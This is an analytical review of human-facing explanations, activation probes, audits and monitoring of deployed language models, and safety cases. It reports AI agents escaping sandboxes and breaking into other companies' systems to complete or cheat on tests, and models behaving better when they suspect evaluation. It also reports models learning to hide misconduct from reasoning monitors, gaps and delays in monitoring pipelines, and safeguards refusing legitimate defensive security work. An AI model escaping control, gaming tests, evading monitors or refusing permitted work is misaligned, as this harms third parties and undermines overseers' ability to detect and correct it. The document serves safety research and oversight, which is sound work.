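Explanations recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The 95% interval for this benefit is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the results are compatible with no benefit or with a recovery of more than half. Unlike the highlights on beer reviews, these explanations did not clearly do harm, but clinicians who had them were still far less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

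A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for a model that generally helped. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with AI predictions, and then with explanations added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

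### Reading a language model's reasoning

Recent experiments now study the written reasoning of language models, which is a black-box explanation and may not be faithful. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in solutions by GPT-5 and showed 50 participants six formats of each solution. They left some solutions correct so they could also count false alarms.

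| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

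Participants most often chose the plan as their favourite format, but they located far more errors and raised fewer false alarms with plain reasoning. They voted subproblems the best format for locating errors, though it produced the most false alarms. At the observed rates, a batch of 100 answers with 10 wrong would lead to about 7 false alarms with plain reasoning and 19 with subproblems.

Those false-alarm rates rest on very few answers. Each participant judged each format on only one problem in this part of the study, so 7.7% and 20.8% could be as few as 2 false alarms in 26 answers and 5 in 24. Each participant also saw all six versions of a problem, and comparing them may have made errors easier to find. The gap in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously, but for one of the three kinds of problem, Lim and colleagues could plant errors in only two of the formats, so the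 tests differed between formats.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 participants each checked four answers to maths problems, two of which contained mistakes that a Llama model had made by itself. One group saw ordinary reasoning, and the other saw reasoning split into linked, self-contained steps. Participants rated the structured version higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and ease of use. But those who used it judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

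More worryingly, 13 of the 37 participants who saw structured reasoning recognised at least one of the two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning. That difference could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the format people preferred helped them. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, since the structured answers were about three times as long.

Length is likely to be a bigger problem in practice. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' study averaged fewer than four steps, while reasoning models can write many pages. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning overwhelming and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. Some checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

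### Why a fluent answer persuades

A convincing explanation should raise confidence in an answer only if the model produces one more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing a convincing explanation should raise a person's confidence from 84% to about 85%. A person who becomes nearly certain is giving fluent writing too much weight as evidence of accuracy.

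Wrong answers to the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study were easy to defend. No automated method could produce usable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI recommended a wrong option, people who read the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

People also look less closely at reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. In the *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) experiments, agreement with the model's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more and trusted more detected fewer errors. They had the most trouble noticing missing steps, probably because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

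Query interfaces have the same weakness, because another language model writes their answers. Those answers can be wrong without any sign of doubt, and a doctor can't check them by looking up what the model's internal states represent. People might even trust an answer more if they know it came from "inside the model", though none of these experiments tested that.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask for people's own judgement first. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. Those who saw the model's formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes, although seeing it gave no advantage either. However, the evidence that estimating first helped comes from comparing separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first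 or not. This approach also requires people to judge each case twice, which a busy clinic may not accept.

A fourth experiment randomly assigned 800 people to see or not see a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved people away from the inflated prediction, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, whereas an operator would need a detector for unusual cases, and people might start to ignore its warnings if too many were false alarms.

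Showing uncertainty can direct people's attention to the cases that need it. In Bansal and colleagues' sample of 50 beer reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 recommendations with the lowest confidence. The classifier's original confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so getting useful ones took extra work. Confidence scores also don't protect against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The study can't show how much the scores contributed to the 89% accuracy, because everyone who had AI help saw them.

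The team also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow uncertain recommendations, which helps only if they can find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Researchers have begun to add confidence scores to query interfaces. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested several ways of scoring an oracle's answers when it looks for a secret word. The probability that the oracle assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.66 for every oracle (chance is 0.5). That is enough to help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but too weak to justify accepting an answer unchecked. The paper also cites Jakkli and colleagues (2026), who found that half of the oracles' free-form answers were too generic to check.

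### What is missing for query interfaces

No published trial appears to have measured whether people detect more errors when they use a query interface that reads activations. Karvonen and colleagues describe their oracles as an accessible alternative to specialised tools, but their evidence comes from auditing benchmarks. Bazzani and Mossing also used auditing tasks, with language models as judges.

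The closest studies with people did not directly measure whether explanations help them catch a model's mistakes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a dashboard that showed users what a chatbot seemed to assume about them, based on its activations. Participants said they valued it for spotting biased behaviour, but this doesn't show how often they spotted it. The same paper mentions a competition on whether interpretability tools could help people find planted backdoors, though in image classifiers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether people could recognise the pattern behind a sparse autoencoder's features. They often could, but using a feature to catch a mistake is much harder.

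### A trial that would settle the question

A useful trial would give experts, such as doctors, a set of realistic cases with a model's advice, some of it wrong. Researchers would randomly assign each expert to one of these conditions:

- the advice and the model's confidence, with no explanation;
- the same, plus the model's written reasoning;
- the same as the first, plus a query interface that reads the model's activations;
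- the same interface, except that its answers come from the transcript alone.

Barez's agenda for expert correction includes comparisons with giving experts no explanation and with giving them written reasoning, but there are no results yet. The transcript-only condition would show whether the activations add anything or whether people benefit just from being able to ask questions. Experts should not know which version of the interface they are using.

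Planting the errors is harder than in Lim and colleagues' study. If researchers edit a finished answer, the mistake is only in the text, not in the activations behind the original answer, so the model has to make the mistake itself. Researchers could train it, as in the auditing games, to give weight to an irrelevant factor such as hair colour, and confirm the effect by changing only that factor in the patient's file. They should also include mistakes it makes without such training, since planted faults may be unusually easy to read.

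Each expert might see 40 cases, 10 of them with wrong advice. Suppose experts catch half of the errors without an explanation, and the correlation between one expert's answers is 0.1. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%, the trial would need about 32 experts in each condition, or about 73 for an improvement to 60%. Four conditions would therefore need about 130 to 290 experts, fewer than Jabbour and colleagues recruited. Including more cases with wrong advice would reduce the number of experts needed, but experts who expect frequent errors may check more carefully than they would at work.

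The main result would be the detection rate, reported with false alarms and time taken. If detection and false alarms rose together, the interface might only have made experts more suspicious. If the interface did no better than written reasoning, an operator would have little reason to pay for it as an aid to experts. The researchers should also report separately on cases where the interface gave a false account of the model, because an interface that helps on average could still lead experts to drop a correct objection.

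## Internal monitoring and investigation of deployed models

Nobody has yet tested query interfaces in a trial with human experts, but developers already run a simpler tool on live traffic. A probe scores each conversation from the model's internals, and software acts on the score without anyone having to interpret it. Developers have also examined the internals of particular models before release and after incidents. These models are closed, so nearly all the figures come from the companies that built them.

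### A probe that screens requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a criminal and a security engineer may ask nearly the same question. The work informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published figures come from test sets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitored model.

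The probe reads activations at one middle layer of the model while the model processes the user's request. It scores every token and combines the scores into one number for the prompt. If that number exceeds a threshold, the software can trigger a safeguard instead of letting the model answer as usual. A second language model could also read every request, but this might double the cost of the service if the second model were as capable as the first. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

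The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. If $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's direction,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1.

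Taking the highest token score instead causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a harmless 500-token prompt sets off a false alarm about once in 2,000 times, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so more than half the time.

Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise. Their selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

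$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that depends on the activations. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token has less influence.

The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify the same requests. The first three numeric columns show false alarms, and the last three show missed attacks.

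| Method | Ordinary short prompts | Harmless security questions | Ordinary long prompts | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Highest token score | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
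| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The plain average missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. The selected probe handled long prompts well even though the team had trained it only on short ones. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the conversations that become harmful over several turns, even though its training data included examples of this kind.

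Some claims for these probes are stronger than the results support. Kramár and colleagues describe them in one place as better than language model classifiers and in another as comparable. They chose thresholds and ranked methods by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the wide margins of error, "comparable" is the fairer description. The weighted error alone is not enough for an operator to judge a probe, because one with an error of 2.64% can still miss one short attack in twelve.

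A probe works on the activations of one particular model, so a developer has to check it again, and probably retrain it, after each update to that model. Its performance also depends partly on the random starting point for training, so the team trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts.

### Ten million requests and a hundred attacks

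When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

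$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

An operator who blocked every flagged request would turn away about 100 harmless ones for each attack stopped. A better detection rate would hardly change this ratio, because even perfect detection adds only one true alert. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but let more attacks through. At the selected Gemini probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, the same traffic would produce about 70,000 false alerts.

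This is why developers follow the probe with a second check that uses more compute but runs only on the flagged requests. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the true alerts and clears 99% of the false ones. About 94 true and 100 false alerts remain, so roughly half are real, and the second classifier reads only 0.1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second classifier flags the same harmless questions as the probe, far more than 100 false alerts will remain.

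Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests with low scores passed, requests with high scores counted as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap.

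False alarms can also block people defending computer systems. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's Claude models in its defence, but they refused because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. The company then turned to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It is not clear whether a probe was involved in the refusals, but the requests were of the kind covered by the table's second column, where even the selected probe flagged about one harmless question in 15.

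### A probe that keeps running during the reply

Google's probe monitors only the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also monitors the reply as the model writes it. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. A linear probe scores each token, using the activations from all of the model's layers. A running average smooths the scores.
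2. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the request and the reply together, since a reply can look harmless out of context.
3. The software combines the two results:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

4. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses, and the user gets no more of the reply.

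Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge a reply before it is finished. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them may go on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each position $t$ by

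$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores as harmless count for very little, so it pays almost no penalty for rating the opening paragraph as harmless. A confident alarm during a harmless reply counts heavily, as it should when one alarm can cut off everything that follows.

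The probe adds almost no computation to running the model. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe also works well alongside the second classifier. On attacks written by testers, its scores agreed less closely with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier therefore caught more attacks than either alone. This is good evidence that the two miss different attacks, but for the base-rate calculation to hold, they must also make different mistakes on harmless requests. The probe was weaker on these requests, flagging more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

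Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow" deployment, which records what a safeguard would have done without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. On 10 million requests, that would mean about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of those requests were attacks, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. The deployment can't show what share of attacks the system caught, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

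The first version of the system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their own measurements on production traffic make the improvement look smaller:

| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
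|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is that the probe-based system needed about an eighth of the extra computing power of the two-stage system without a probe, though it refused slightly more often.

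The last column comes from tests in which outside participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the probe-based system. A vulnerability counted as serious if it drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The participants found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that drew answers to all eight questions. If the system were only as robust as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would yield one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time, so better robustness is plausible but not firmly established. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the UK and US government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI with testing versions of the system, which is more outside scrutiny than most white-box work on closed models receives.

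Monitors that read activations can fail against attackers who can optimise against them. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Both companies' probes look for users who misuse a model in one known way. An audit before release must also cover the model's own conduct, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document released with the model in 2025, describes an attempt to measure this effect by steering.

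Researchers tested the model in 100 scenarios where it could misbehave, and it took no misaligned action. When they steered it to suppress its internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8% to 9%. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

With no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 3%. A rise to 8% or 9% is therefore unlikely to be chance if the steered model was tested on a similar number of scenarios. But these were the highest rates, so the typical effect of steering was smaller. Steering can also change more than its target, so a rise like this is weak evidence that the target was responsible unless it is compared with the effect of equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

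The audit is evidence that the original score of zero was too reassuring. The 8% rate is not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use, because the scenarios offered unusual temptations and users never get the steered version. Testers without access to the activations could have tried to make the scenarios more realistic, but they could not have removed the model's suspicion while keeping the scenarios the same.

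Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models called Natural Language Autoencoders to describe activations in words. In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these autoencoders indicated that the model suspected a test in some runs without writing that it did. Auditors who discard every transcript that mentions a test would therefore still keep some in which the model may have behaved well because it suspected one.

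This finding is harder to check than the steering result because the descriptions contain invented details and the measure is suited only to comparing tests. An auditor could still use the measure to find which scenarios make the model least suspicious, and give more weight to its behaviour in those.

### How investigators found the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. In each, the researchers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into released versions, so the incidents can't show whether a production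 monitor would have stopped the break-ins.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious.

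This search faced the same base-rate problem as a live monitor. The first stage flagged about 2% of the transcripts, with only one known incident for every 2.3 million flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Both stages worked on text and needed no access to activations.

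### What the model was thinking when it acted

Explaining the incidents is a different task from finding them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Internal evidence could be most useful for assessing claims about a model's reasoning, because the same action can result from confusion or from disregard for the people affected.

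The January incident shows what investigators can learn without interpretability. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its assigned target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but the environment did not let it. The model then found another organisation's machine on the internet, used a password from a file to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's private information.

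To work out what the model believed, Anthropic used its written reasoning and its answers to researchers' questions about the incident. Only 1% of the reasoning blocks mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated party. In 79% of its answers, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic was less worried about this case than about the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop.

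Neither source involves activations. The 1% figure is based on what the model wrote, which may leave out things it represented internally, and the model may have reconstructed its later answers after the fact. A probe applied just before the break-in could provide a third source by testing whether the model represented the machine as real. SC Media reports no such measurement for this incident.

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless helped assess these incidents, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives as an example of work the team has invested in significantly. The findings reported for the January incident don't show what the team's methods revealed beyond what was in the transcripts.

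Even a good internal measurement would not fully explain why the model acted. If the model attacked the machine because it believed the machine was part of the exercise, then it would have stopped had it believed otherwise. Investigators can test this without reading activations, by restarting the model from the same point many times, with and without a clear statement that the machine belongs to someone else.

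The Hugging Face breach raises the same questions about motive. BTPM reports OpenAI's explanation that its models were trying to cheat on a test. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their closed environment, correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the answers, and broke in. Transcripts and system logs could support this whole explanation, and BTPM mentions no evidence from activations. This is consistent with the claim that the published investigations used no internal evidence but doesn't confirm it, because a news report may leave out how investigators reached their conclusions.

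Independent reviewers of internal evidence would also need more access than Anthropic appears to be preparing to give METR. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of all four of its incidents, and was assembling transcripts for it. Outsiders can use such transcripts to check claims about a model's written reasoning, but to check claims about its activations they would need the recorded activations or the chance to run the model themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a further report, dated 9 October 2026, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, so the number of cases to review is growing.

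### Less to learn from written reasoning

Investigators and monitors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey gave the possible decline of this source of information as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that might improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

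The concern about written reasoning comes from two reports. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people reading it are less able to catch problems.

The Anthropic result shows that a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, but the same model may still write down most of its reasoning when it has room to. The OpenAI result is closer to what an operator needs to know because it concerns how informative the written reasoning is. Both results come from the developers, and an interpretability team has an interest in concluding that its methods are becoming more necessary. But OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that its newer model was harder to monitor, which makes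 its finding more credible.

If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, white-box monitoring will be more necessary, but the available tools will not improve as a result. On most of the AuditBench models, varied prompts exposed planted faults more often than the white-box tools did. Researchers also use text to check those tools, so with less written reasoning it will be harder to confirm that a probe for an unspoken intention detects that intention.

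Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier, and its aims include finding a rigorous way to determine why a model took a harmful action. Two of the largest interpretability teams in industry are therefore working on questions that an incident investigator would ask. Both still do basic research, but they now expect partial understanding of a model to be useful before a complete account exists.

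Developers may also be able to limit the decline in monitorability. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. The company also assesses whether significant new algorithms would make a model harder to monitor before using them in training. A company that does this could reject a method that makes a model more capable but hides more of its reasoning. It would need to decide in advance how much monitorability it is willing to lose, and Mathur reports no such limit.

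## From internal evidence to an assurance that a model is safe to operate

A probe that detects misbehaviour makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the alarm in time and the action works. Six conditions must hold before an operator can rely on oversight based on a finding about a model's internals, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The description is faithful | Tests on cases that look alike but differ in whether the model misbehaves |
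| It covers the inputs met in use | Rates of missed cases and false alarms on each kind of real traffic |
| It survives updates | The same rates, measured again on every new version |
| The signal arrives in time | The delay before an alert, compared with how long the harm takes |
| Someone has the authority and knowledge to act | Named people on duty, and records of how they handled real and staged alerts |
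| The action works | Exercises in which staff stop a misbehaving system and check what keeps running |

If each link held 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would work about 74% of the time. Improving one link to 99% would raise that to only 77%. Interpretability research mostly improves the first three links, while the others depend on staffing, authority and computer security.

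### One probe, from the flag to the person on call

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents involves all six links. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system as of August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Classifiers read the activations at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

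By October the system had four stages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language press report. When the probe flags something, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then read the agent's full history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

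OpenAI has tuned the probe to catch as many cases as possible and relies on the later stages to remove false alarms. Testers would need matched cases to find out what the probe detects, such as an agent that logs in to a server with permission and one that does the same without it. A probe that flags both has learned to recognise logins. It could still be a useful first filter, but it would be little help in judging whether the agent was exceeding its authority. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and its October description gives no detection rates.

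Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probe does not flag. The sample is more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them, since each missed case has only a 1 in 20 chance of being reviewed. If the probe misses $n$ cases, the chance that the sample contains none of them is $0.95^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 58. So if the reviewer finds no missed cases in the sample, there could still be up to about 58 in the unflagged traffic, however much traffic there was. If the reviewer recognises only half of the cases it reads, this limit rises to about 118.

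Some traffic bypasses the probe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity. In these cases, the first alarm comes from a language model reading text. METR and Redwood Research, which tested an earlier version of the system, also found gaps that could leave some traffic unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

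Updates are a particular problem during training, because the weights keep changing. Training can also teach a model to avoid detection. OpenAI found in earlier work that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its written reasoning may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop. When monitors flag a training sample, the company therefore keeps it in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged. This protects the monitors' ability to detect misconduct, but training may reinforce any misconduct that earned a high reward.

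OpenAI's published alert times are encouraging. In a replay of the July break-in, the current monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. In September the monitors detected a real escape from a training environment within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay, and the company built the current monitors after it knew what the July attack looked like. Both times also measure the whole monitoring system, so we can't tell from them how much the probe contributed.

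False alarms limit how quickly people respond to other alerts. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at any hour, Diario TI reports. Alerts about other traffic are limited to working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. A working-hours alert triggered at 7 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is 62 hours, about twice the warning time in the replay. The July incident began in an evaluation, not in training, so alerts about a similar one might be limited to working hours.

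Help Net Security reports that the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the people who want the run to continue have to justify it, which is safer, but only if someone is there to apply the rule. In October OpenAI was still working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses in time. Staff also need to know enough to disagree with the automated investigator, because its fluent summary could lead them to accept a wrong conclusion. Managers could check this by adding staged incidents to the real alerts and counting how many of the staged ones staff dismiss.

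Even a prompt pause may not end an incident. In July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials there and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Pausing the model would not cancel stolen credentials or stop programs already running on other machines. The response is more limited outside OpenAI, where a version of the system monitors some customers' use. It can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, so a customer who relies on it needs someone of their own who can act.

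### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together. The UK's AI Safety Institute defined it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic adopted this definition in 2024 when it published sketches of such arguments, and warned that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and aimed for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that gave an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

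*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases, which other safety-critical industries have long used, to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The argument in a safety case applies only to a stated context, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also include in their definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case for a model in a sealed test environment doesn't cover the same model with access to a customer's email.

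Suppose a developer's main claim is that a training run will not harm anyone's computer systems. The developer might support it with two smaller claims: that agents are unlikely to leave the sandbox, and that staff will stop any escaped agent before it causes harm. The evidence about the probe supports only part of the second claim. If agents escape in 1% of runs and staff stop them in time in 74% of those cases, about 0.3% of runs end in harm. But an agent capable of escaping may be better than average at avoiding detection, so the 74% has to come from tests with agents that are capable of escaping.

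OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new abilities bring new, complex behaviour. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, but not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend monitoring that misses very little, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and thresholds that block a run if a model recognises tests too often.

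By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without leading to harm.

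In this scheme, activation probes help OpenAI notice problems by helping to decide which transcripts deserve a closer look, but the case that a model behaves as intended rests mostly on behavioural evidence. The methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* are fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct, all of which mainly examine behaviour.

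Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. METR reviewed Anthropic's method and, according to thezvi's summary, questioned it but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can hold both views, for instance by judging that current models lack the ability to do great harm, regardless of the developer's argument. But that reason may no longer apply if the next model is more capable, and the developer would then need a sound method.

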